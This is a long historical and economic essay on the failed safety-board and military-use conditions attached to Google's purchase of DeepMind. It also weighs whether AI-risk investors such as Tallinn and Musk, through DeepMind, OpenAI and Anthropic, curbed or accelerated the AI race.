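The safety board first met on 14 August 2015, almost nineteen months after the sale. Musk hosted the meeting in a conference room at SpaceX, according to Metz and colleagues. Isaacson names Larry Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, Hassabis and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the attendees. The *Book review* on Millicosm says that Hassabis had invited Musk to join partly to avoid hard feelings about the sale.

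The meeting ended without agreement. Musk and Page had fallen out over AI at the party in Napa Valley about a month earlier, so they were unlikely to settle who should control it. Isaacson calls this the board's only meeting. Musk's chief of staff told him that Musk left thinking it was a sham. This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's 2019 account of an Ethics Board that still had its powers. The board in the contract may have been separate from the group that met at SpaceX, or it may have existed mostly on paper by then.

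Musk later blamed Page, who he said "did not care about AI safety, or at least at the time he didn't" (Fortune, 2023). Musk worried that a man with that attitude ran Google, which had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and almost unlimited money. But Musk is a poor witness on this point, because he had started two competitors to Google by the time he gave the interview.

Musk was already planning OpenAI around the time of the meeting. A few weeks after the party in Napa Valley, he had a dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers that led to the founding of OpenAI that December. Before the launch, Musk told his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever other donors did not, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

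Google could hardly keep telling Musk about DeepMind's plans while he funded a rival and hired Google's researchers. Musk could reply that he needed a rival because Google would not accept real oversight, but even if he was right, he could no longer serve as an independent board member.

Hoffman had a similar problem later, when he joined OpenAI's board. A safety board needed outsiders who understood AI and were important enough to contradict Page in person. In 2015, many such people were investing in AI or considering it. A professor or a retired judge would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but Google could have ignored them more easily.

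### Trying again, 2015 to 2017

Mallaby's biography of Hassabis describes how DeepMind's founders spent the next two years trying to get something stronger. One plan was for a nine-member board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent, Alphabet, and three independents. To win a disputed vote, DeepMind or Alphabet would have needed two of the independents, so it would have mattered a great deal who chose them.

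The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. They each promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails, and they normally take no profits. DeepMind would have had no shares for Google to own, which would have dealt with the main weakness of the 2014 contract.

An independent DeepMind would have needed its own money, so the founders looked for $5 billion in outside pledges, nearly eight times what Google had paid for the company. Hoffman offered $1 billion. The full $5 billion would have covered about sixty years of DeepMind's losses at the 2015 rate, although its costs were growing quickly.

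The pledges mainly strengthened the founders' threat to resign, take some of the researchers with them and start again with Hoffman's money. They could not force Google to sell. If the founders had left, Google would have kept the software and everything else DeepMind had made since 2010, and Hoffman's offer was only a fifth of the target.

Google refused, most likely for commercial reasons. If it had kept funding DeepMind under the nine-member board, six people from outside Alphabet could have outvoted it on what to do with the results. If others had taken over the funding, Google would have lost control of a leading AI laboratory just as AI was becoming central to its business. DeepMind's work was also starting to help Google directly, for example by managing the energy use of its data centres. Alphabet's directors would have had trouble explaining to shareholders why they were giving up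 control of DeepMind.

The talks went on for years after that, until Alphabet called them off in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which cites the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out as well as the non-profit structure. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work, although in 2014 the founders had wanted independent people to keep a check on Google.

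Suleyman had by then left DeepMind for a policy job at Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The merger ended what remained of DeepMind's separate existence, but Hassabis gained influence inside Google because he now ran the combined laboratory.

Internal review had some value. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* credits a DeepMind committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes. Google set up a council of outside advisers in 2019, which met strong resistance and failed. But a committee of employees is in a weak position when management has already decided what to do.

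### The ban on military use

The ban on military work looked easier to keep than the promise of a safety board, because it did not depend on anyone recognising AGI. But it applied only to DeepMind's technology, so Google was free to do military work elsewhere. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google abandoned the project and promised in its AI principles not to build weapons or surveillance technology. DeepMind and Hassabis also signed a pledge that year not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

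Google's promise was narrower than the condition of the sale, since an army can use AI for many things besides weapons. It lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the wording about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post about the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified military networks (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026)). Google's contract lets the government use Gemini models for any lawful purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

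Google DeepMind develops Gemini, so the contract looks like what the founders tried to rule out in 2014. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls the outcome "a cautionary tale". Google's lawyers might argue that the condition covered the technology of a small London company, and that a much larger laboratory, formed nine years later, developed Gemini. They may never have to, because nobody outside Google is known to have the right to enforce the condition.

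Alex Turner, the researcher named in the OECD's title, worked on AI safety. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending several months trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence. Senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not sign the deal.

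Turner lost this argument and is angry about it, so he may judge other people too harshly. But his account shows how few formal channels there were. He had to rely on petitions, direct messages and an old pledge, and he suggested that Dean lead a new review body. An independent safety board with power over military contracts would have been the obvious place to send his proposal.

### Google's side

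Google's leaders argue that they still weigh the risks and that refusing to work with governments would be irresponsible. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice-president of global affairs, said the company had a "robust process" for checking defence work against its AI principles. The test was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Claw Times reports that Hassabis told the same meeting that he was "very comfortable" with the approach and that "it's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments".

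This is a serious argument. A ban on all military use would also exclude purely defensive work, such as protecting an army's computers from hackers. The Pentagon also had seven other companies to turn to, so a refusal by Google might have had little effect on what the armed forces could do. Hassabis is entitled to change his mind about a condition he set in 2014, when AI could do far less and governments had less need of it.

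Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner quotes, is harder to accept because Hassabis had co-written the post about dropping one of them. Google also both defines Lue's test and judges whether it has met it. Once Google has agreed to any lawful use, the government decides what to do with the models, within laws that mostly predate them.

Staff have continued to press the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the military contracts in October 2026 (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition at Google DeepMind. The company said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny, *Google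 DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. If they win it, the union could object on behalf of staff when Google broke the agreement, which is more than the sale conditions seem to have provided. The right would protect employees who refused a project, but Google could still give the work to somebody else.

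### Hassabis gives up day-to-day control

For twelve years after the sale, Hassabis was probably a bigger check on Google than any document. He ran the laboratory, Google did not want to lose him, and he had thought about AI risk since before he founded DeepMind. But such a safeguard lasts only as long as the person keeps both his views and his job.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive himself. Some employees asked whether Hassabis would keep any real influence over the laboratory's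 direction (Fortune, 2026).

A Google spokesperson said Hassabis chose the new role to concentrate on scientific breakthroughs and on shaping the future of AGI. He had been spending more of his time planning an independent safety body for the whole industry, which he compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He had discussed the plan with the US Treasury secretary, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In July he had publicly proposed an industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories helping to test models.

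Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now setting up such a body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would at least be outside Google, unlike the ethics board of 2021. But if the companies pay for it and can leave whenever they like, it could be as weak as the safety board.

### Terms that might have lasted

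The founders could have asked for stronger terms in 2014. For example, they could have kept DeepMind's technology in a separate company and licensed it to Google, with the licence ending if Google used it for military work. Or they could have given an outside trust a "golden share", a special share whose owner must agree before the company can change certain rules. Under either arrangement, someone outside Google could have gone to court to enforce the terms.

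Google might have paid less for DeepMind on those terms, or walked away. Facebook had refused even the weaker conditions. A trust would also have needed good information about the laboratory and trustees with no stake in a competitor, which the meeting at SpaceX suggests is hard to arrange. Still, the founders had far more bargaining power before the sale than after. By the time they proposed a company limited by guarantee, a much better design than the 2014 contract, Google already owned DeepMind and could say no.

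## Investing to displace careless money

Tallinn invested for a different reason than Musk. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). By then he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety.

A start-up sells a limited number of shares in each funding round, so an investor worried about AI risk who buys some of them may keep an indifferent one out. The company has the same amount to spend either way, but one of its owners now cares whether its technology is dangerous. This can work even if the worried investor discovers nothing, but only if an indifferent investor would otherwise have bought the shares.

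### How much money the company gains

If the worried investor puts in M, and others would have supplied a share p of that money had he stayed away, the company raises (1 − p)M more than it would have without him.

Musk put $5 million into DeepMind, and p is the share of that money other people would have supplied without him. If p was 0.8, they would have supplied $4 million, and the company gained only $1 million from his decision. If p was 0, they would have supplied nothing, and the company gained the full $5 million.

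Nobody can measure p, because each funding round happens only once. An investor who fears AI has a motive to guess high, since a high p means his money did little to help build it. Founders tend to tell their early backers that their money helped a great deal.

A famous investor may also attract others. If Musk's name had persuaded people to put in another $3 million, his $5 million investment would have increased DeepMind's funding by $8 million, and p would have been −0.6.

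Displaced investors still have their money and may well buy shares in another AI company. If a fraction q of the displaced money goes to rivals, AI companies as a group gain (1 − p)M + qpM. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, Musk's $5 million would have added $1 million to DeepMind and $2 million to its rivals. If q is 1, the group gains the full $5 million however high p is, even if DeepMind would have raised nearly all of that money without him.

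### Displacement and bargaining power

The benefit of displacement depends on how the investor uses his position. If he votes and advises exactly as the displaced investor would have, only the list of shareholders changes. He needs bargaining power to get something the founders would rather not give, such as a limit on what they build. But (1 − p)M also measures that power, because it is the amount the company loses if he withdraws.

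The main difficulty with Tallinn's argument is that a worried investor has little bargaining power when his money displaces other investors' money. In a crowded round, he adds little to what the company would have raised anyway, but the founders can reject his conditions and sell the shares to someone else. A company that is short of money will listen to him, but then nearly everything he invests is money it would not otherwise have raised.

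Small investors can sometimes gain influence because founders want them in particular to be involved. DeepMind made Tallinn a director although his fund ended up with only about 1 percent of the company. His money alone could hardly have bought him that seat. But founders usually offer this kind of influence to people they already agree with, and it may not survive a serious disagreement.

An investor can also pay for influence by accepting a worse deal. Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp, in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2025), showed that a responsible fund can change a firm's behaviour, even when ordinary investors would finance the firm anyway, if the fund is willing to give up some of its return in exchange. For example, if other investors offer a start-up $5 million for 10 percent of its shares, an investor worried about safety could offer the same $5 million for 9 percent,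 on condition that the company appoints a safety director. The founders would keep the extra 1 percent in return for agreeing. There is no record of Tallinn, Musk or Founders Fund offering DeepMind or Vicarious a bargain like this.

### DeepMind in 2010 and Vicarious in 2014

DeepMind's first round is a good example of a low p, because Hassabis had no other serious offer. If p was 0.2, about $1.8 million of the $2.25 million from Founders Fund was additional. The fund had a lot of bargaining power but seems to have used most of it to get a low price.

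The displacement argument fits Tallinn's own investment better. He invested a year later, when DeepMind already had a well-known backer and was easier to pitch to other investors. Still, nobody has named an investor who wanted his shares and couldn't get them, so p may have been fairly low for him too.

By March 2014 Vicarious, by contrast, could almost certainly have replaced Musk's money, since Zuckerberg and Bezos were also buying shares that year. If he put in $5 million and p was 0.9, Vicarious gained $500,000 from him. But it also had little reason to accept conditions, and a year later it was doing nothing about superintelligence. Musk probably did displace another investor, but with no visible effect on how Vicarious behaved.

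Google's money was the most important to displace. Musk and Nosek tried to displace it at the end of 2013, when doing so would have taken hundreds of millions of dollars. Displacing a few venture capitalists from the early rounds was much cheaper, but it left the founders free to sell to anyone.

### Buying in or staying away

Economists have studied a similar choice for investors who dislike pollution. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared refusing to hold a harmful company's shares with holding them and voting for better conduct. They concluded that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people. Refusing to hold the shares works better when most investors are purely selfish, though neither approach usually achieves the best outcome in that case.

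Investors worried about AI risk never had a majority at DeepMind, which is one reason not to invest. Another is that the model assumes shareholders can vote on how the company behaves, but DeepMind's shareholders had no say in its research.

The usual objection to not investing, that somebody else will buy the shares, is strong for a large listed company whose shares trade every day but weak for DeepMind in 2010. An investor who wanted to delay AGI could therefore have achieved more by refusing to fund DeepMind's first round than by refusing almost any later investment. But he would also have given up any chance of influencing the founders, and an indifferent backer might eventually have invested and objected to the safety conditions in 2014.

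### Tallinn and Anthropic

Tallinn had a chance to apply these lessons in 2021, when several researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He already knew one of them, Dario Amodei, through MIRI. He had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI, and met Amodei and others there regularly, but never put money into it, according to Semafor. (Kahn had described him as an early OpenAI backer.)

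Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. If Amodei was already asking several people, it is more likely that someone else would have invested if Tallinn had not.

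Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, which raised $124 million. The company's announcement also listed Moskovitz and the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt as investors. Moskovitz was by then a major funder of AI-risk work, so Tallinn may have displaced some money from people who were as worried as he was, and doing that would not have made Anthropic's investors more careful.

Investing in Anthropic could also have a different justification. People who spoke to Semafor said its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Someone who trusted the founders might have wanted Anthropic to have more money, so that at least one leading laboratory was careful. But this justification depends on a low p, because the more completely Tallinn displaced other investors, the less credit he can take for Anthropic's existence.

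Tallinn saw the danger at the time. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused company, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because it meant one more competitor.

He did not want a board seat this time. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. This was probably wise, since he could hardly have put Anthropic's interests first while his institute campaigned for AI companies to pause.

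Instead, Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. He said he was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board and stepped down in 2024. This arrangement was better than the one Tallinn had at DeepMind, because he remained free to speak while someone he trusted saw the board papers. But Muehlhauser had only one vote, and the arrangement lasted only as long as he stayed on the board.

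Anthropic soon attracted much larger investors. Google had put in $300 million by early 2023. Founders Fund also invested, and helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement. That round was more than 240 times the size of the Series A and valued the company at $380 billion. Thiel's fund took part at that price even though he had thought DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream in 2012. With so much money available, the absence of one worried investor would have made little difference to Anthropic. Tallinn told Hsu that as the board grew, each stakeholder had less and less of a voice.

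### "Plan A failed"

By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that his strategy was doomed. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded had signed it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided acting in public. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

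Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most careful laboratory. He credited it with delaying the release of Claude for safety reasons and with supporting government oversight. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

Besides criticizing Anthropic for refusing to sign a letter, he told Hsu that a company that slows down on its own just drops out of the race while the others carry on. If that is right, the shareholders' good intentions make little difference, because their company faces the same competitors as one with careless owners. Displacement could still work if worried investors owned most of the leading companies and made them slow down together, but they have never come close to that.

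Tallinn also said that Hassabis had once planned for DeepMind to build up a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make its systems safer. According to Tallinn, this plan no longer worked once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed. Tallinn had himself invested in DeepMind and then led the first funding round of Anthropic, one of those rivals. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic too. If so, he also helped finance a company that made his own strategy harder.

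By the time Tallinn backed Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI had been competing with DeepMind for years, so the plan was already in trouble. His worry about proliferation was still reasonable, because a careful company may behave better than its rivals and also make it harder for any of them to stop.

Investors also have trouble telling which founders are careful. Tallinn told Hsu that many AI leaders sincerely believe in the danger but also have a practical reason to acknowledge it. Talented researchers understand the risk and are less willing to work for somebody who dismisses it. Founders who want money from worried investors have another reason to express concern.

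Tallinn took some encouragement from Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back its Mythos model. He called it the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not regulate themselves. Hsu, who believed Tallinn had a permanent observer's seat on Anthropic's board, asked whether he had played a part in the decision. Tallinn said he had not done so directly. He added that it was hard to follow events from outside the Bay Area, and that he did not think he could make any of the companies do something it did not want to.

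Tallinn has since relied more on public pressure. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for broad support from scientists and the public before anyone rushes to build it. In 2026 Tallinn said that lobbying had made little progress with the US administration, and that he was turning to building popular demand for rules. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, he told the BBC in December that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. He said AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". He would let people keep using existing models during a moratorium. He described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction, although he had led the company's first funding round.

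### Can the profits pay for safety?

Investors worried about AI risk can also argue that somebody will get rich from AI, and that it should be somebody who will spend the money on making AI safe. This argument is strongest in a crowded funding round. If others would have supplied the same money anyway, the investor adds nothing to the company's budget but takes profits that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The investor doesn't need influence over the company, but does need to earn a good return and be willing to give it away.

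The shares are also worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. But the money arrives after the company has succeeded, when there may be less time to use it.

DeepMind only weakly supports the argument. Tallinn's stake would have fetched about $6.5 million in 2014, which was a lot for the charities of the time but little compared with what he gave later. He told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. His overview of his 2024 philanthropy reports $51 million in grants, and he had set his minimum for the year at the value of 20,000 Ether. His giving in those years seems to have depended more on the price of cryptocurrency than on profits from AI.

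Hsu told Tallinn that an AI had estimated his Anthropic stake at about $10 billion, but warned that this could be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. A tenth of that amount would pay for nearly twenty years of grants at his 2024 rate.

Anthropic's seven founders have far more. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and at the closing price of $97.17 the founders' holdings were worth just over $160 billion, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, or about $128 billion at that price. Tallinn put worldwide spending on AI safety at less than $1 billion a year, so the pledge could in theory fund it for more than a century.

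It is uncertain how much of the money pledged by Anthropic's founders will reach safety work. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The pledge's value is also unstable. At the opening price on the first day of trading it was about $150 billion, more than $20 billion higher than at the close. The founders also have not promised the whole sum to AI safety. InternetUA expects Anthropic's 5,300 employees to give large amounts to effective altruist causes, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI risk. The company has promised another 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which will consider gifts to traditional charities and direct payments to groups of people.

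Much of the profit went to investors with other priorities. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the winners. Another was Sound Ventures, a firm Ashton Kutcher co-founded. Its reported 0.5 percent stake was worth about $8.75 billion at the close. An investor worried about AI risk who had taken its place could have given away billions without increasing the money Anthropic had to spend. This is the strongest case for displacement, and it holds even if shareholders have no say.

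More money may not be what AI safety most needs, however. Tallinn told Hsu that much of the technical research by people worried about AI had ended up helping make AI more capable. He said it is easier to be sure of having an effect than to know whether the effect will be good. Money can pay for campaigns as well as research, but it cannot make governments agree to stop the training of new models. If Tallinn is right that the danger is only a few years away, much of the founders' money could also come too late, since insiders usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell their shares freely.

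Donors who hold AI shares also have a conflict of interest. A grant to a group that wants to halt AI training might reduce the value of the shares that fund their grants. Tallinn has called for a halt anyway. It is harder to expect the same of the founders, who would be paying people to campaign against their own company's main work.

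## Whether the investments sped up the race

Some critics think no amount of later giving can make up for the early investments. They say money and attention from Thiel, Musk and Tallinn helped start a race in which developers build AI faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first.

### The accusation

Metz and colleagues write that the people in the AI industry who say they worry most about AI are "among the most determined to create it and enjoy its riches", and that they justify this with the belief that only they can keep it from endangering the world.

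The donors' own advisers already knew of this complaint. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worries about AI had been to cause DeepMind and OpenAI to be created, and so to speed up progress. Berger was careful not to say that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad.

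In 2025 a critic within the AI safety movement called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and argued that the same pattern had occurred at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the critic's account, founders talk about safety, and people who fear AI fund them or go to work for them. The company comes to depend on a technology giant for computing power. These supporters stop trusting its leaders, and some back a new company that promises to do better.

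Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm of launching OpenAI, which he thought had wrecked the beginnings of cooperation between AI developers. Others pointed out that, by this reasoning, many people who had only helped to popularise AI risk would also be to blame. Yudkowsky had gone further than that by introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. DT Next reports that Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a "critical" part in OpenAI's founding and suggested that he may have earned the Nobel Peace Prize.

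The investments could have sped up AI by paying for DeepMind's research, making AGI research respectable, drawing in Google and Facebook, or provoking people to start rival companies. The evidence is much better for the last of these than for the others.

### How much time the money could have saved

Suppose DeepMind reached a result in January 2016, three months ahead of the next group, and would have needed another 12 months without its early money. The next group would then have reached it first, in April 2016. In that case, the money brought the result forward by only three months, even though it saved DeepMind a year.

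An early investment brings a result forward by at most the time the company would have lost without the money or its lead over the next group, whichever is shorter. If the company would have taken 12 months longer without the money and the next group was 3 months behind, the investment brought the result forward by at most 3 months. If another group got there first anyway, the investment didn't bring the result forward at all.

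The money may have mattered most for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Facebook was also working on Go, but its program was much weaker. If nobody else was close, the early investment sped up AlphaGo by as long as DeepMind would have needed to find another first investor and make up the lost time. That could easily have been a year, though a program that plays Go is not dangerous in itself.

Today's race is mostly about language models. Another part of Google developed the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, in 2017. OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. DeepMind underestimated how much language models would improve just from getting bigger, and it fell behind for a while. Its published research presumably helped other groups a little, but Thiel's £1.4 million cannot have directly sped up results that others reached first.

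This calculation assumes that the group in second place would have worked at the same speed without DeepMind. That is reasonable for a university laboratory with its own plans, but not for a company founded to beat DeepMind. If DeepMind had started a year later, such a rival might have started a year later too. The result would then not have arrived until January 2017, and the early money would have brought it forward by the full 12 months. Competition may also have made both groups work faster than either would have alone, in which case even 12 months is too low. The bound therefore covers only the money's effect through DeepMind's own research, not its effect through provoking rivals.

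### Whether famous backers made AGI respectable

In 2010 a researcher who talked about building AGI risked looking like a crank. Once Thiel and then Musk had invested, others could reason that two successful businessmen had taken the idea seriously. This probably helped DeepMind recruit staff and raise money, though it is hard to find anyone who says they joined or invested for this reason.

The best testimony comes from a later case, Anthropic. Tallinn has said it is plausible that being able to point to investors who shared their worries helped Anthropic's founders recruit their first staff, though he isn't sure. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in the company, partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans. Tallinn says the same concern gave him pause, and that he had a call about it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around that time, but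 he decided to invest. Both men therefore thought that lending their names could do harm separately from their money.

Large companies seem to have cared more about results than about who the early investors were. In testimony before the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, why his company had kept track of DeepMind in about 2015. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes him as saying that deep neural networks were showing promise in fields such as translation. He did not mention DeepMind's early backers, who had sold their shares by then. Vicarious also found it much easier to attract celebrities after Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, which suggests that Google did more than Musk to make AGI respectable.

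Warnings about AI could also attract people to it. Altman credits Yudkowsky with a part in the decision to start OpenAI, referring to Yudkowsky's ideas rather than anyone's investments. Readers who accept that AGI could end the world also learn that it might be possible, and that whoever builds it first could become extraordinarily powerful. Some will conclude that they should build it themselves. If OpenAI's founders reasoned this way, Thiel may have sped up AI through his gifts to the Singularity Institute as well as through his investments, though the same gifts also paid for much of the early work on making AI safe.

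### Google, Facebook and the market for researchers

Musk talked to Page about DeepMind in 2012, and Google bought it just over a year later. But Google was already strong in AI. By 2012 its researchers had a network that could pick out cats in YouTube videos, and that autumn Google won the auction for Hinton and his students. Nadella agreed in his testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning in about 2015, and named Google Brain alongside DeepMind. Buying DeepMind gave Google another excellent laboratory, but it would probably have hired some of the same researchers individually anyway.

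Facebook's case looks more like a reaction to DeepMind. Zuckerberg tried to buy the company but would not accept the founders' safety conditions. After the attempt failed, Facebook announced its own AI laboratory under Yann LeCun on 9 December 2013, about seven weeks before Google's purchase of DeepMind became public.

Facebook had billions of photographs and posts to sort, and good commercial reasons to want people who understood deep learning. If Thiel had never invested in DeepMind, Zuckerberg might well have hired LeCun at about the same time, or even sooner, since he would not have spent months courting Hassabis.

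The new laboratory did not rush towards AGI either. Karen Hao, a journalist and author of a history of OpenAI, reports that GPT-3 excited some of Facebook's researchers in 2020, but that the company's leaders would not give them the computing power to build something similar. LeCun disliked OpenAI's approach of simply making models bigger, and Zuckerberg changed course only after ChatGPT. Facebook's researchers later built Llama, a family of language models whose weights other developers could download and adapt, which certainly spread the technology. But by then the company was responding to OpenAI, not to losing DeepMind nine years earlier.

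### OpenAI as an answer to DeepMind

Musk could not keep DeepMind away from Page, so he helped start a competitor. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, nearly twice what his DeepMind shares had sold for. Metz and colleagues write that he was angry at losing DeepMind and convinced that Page was wrong about the danger of AI. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis did.

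Musk later fell out with Altman and sued. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, lawyers for both sides put years of private emails into evidence. Historians of DeepMind had relied on people's memories, but the emails show what Musk and his colleagues were telling each other at the time.

Musk's account of OpenAI's origin is too simple. On his first day of testimony, he traced the whole of OpenAI to the moment when Page called him a "specieist", as Fortune (2026) reported. Metz and colleagues date that quarrel to July 2015, but Altman had already written to Musk in May of that year to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought that nobody could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Either the quarrel took place earlier, as Isaacson believes, or the plan for a rival was already forming when it happened.

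According to Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk had brought Hassabis up "many, many times" and was "fixated" on him. At a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking was whether Hassabis was evil. Brockman was a defendant, and it suited him to make Musk look obsessed, but Musk's own emails support his account.

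In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman and Brockman that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress". He feared what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This seems to be how Hassabis's hope for a single, careful team looked to someone outside it. In another email that year, Musk complained that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI was in the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play on a miniature football field.

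Hassabis thought OpenAI was making things more dangerous. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk to object to its founders' praise for open-source AI, whose code anyone can take and use. He called the idea "actually very dangerous". OpenAI later became far less open, but its founders had set out to spread the technology as well as to add another laboratory.

Some of Musk's OpenAI co-founders also saw a race. In an undated note, Altman listed "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever" and added that OpenAI had to get there first. ("Brain" is almost certainly Google Brain.) In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. So, they said, OpenAI should not have a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

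In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a member of OpenAI's board, told Musk that there was little chance of a good future unless somebody slowed Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was in the lead. She said that Musk underestimated his own ability to do it. Musk replied that he doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way". Although he had by then owned part of DeepMind, tried to buy all of it and sat on its safety board, he thought he could affect OpenAI's speed but not DeepMind's.

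### From catching up to ChatGPT

The emails are better evidence of how the rivalry changed OpenAI than of why OpenAI began. According to Quartz, Musk said at the trial that he could have started OpenAI as a profit-making company and chose not to. But within about a year of the launch, he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because DeepMind was moving very fast and people at OpenAI had less sense of urgency.

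In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He and Andrej Karpathy, another founder, suggested making it part of Tesla, because Karpathy saw no other way to raise money on Google's scale within ten years. Altman and the others refused, and Musk left. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without dramatic changes at "0%. Not 1%", and said that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis.

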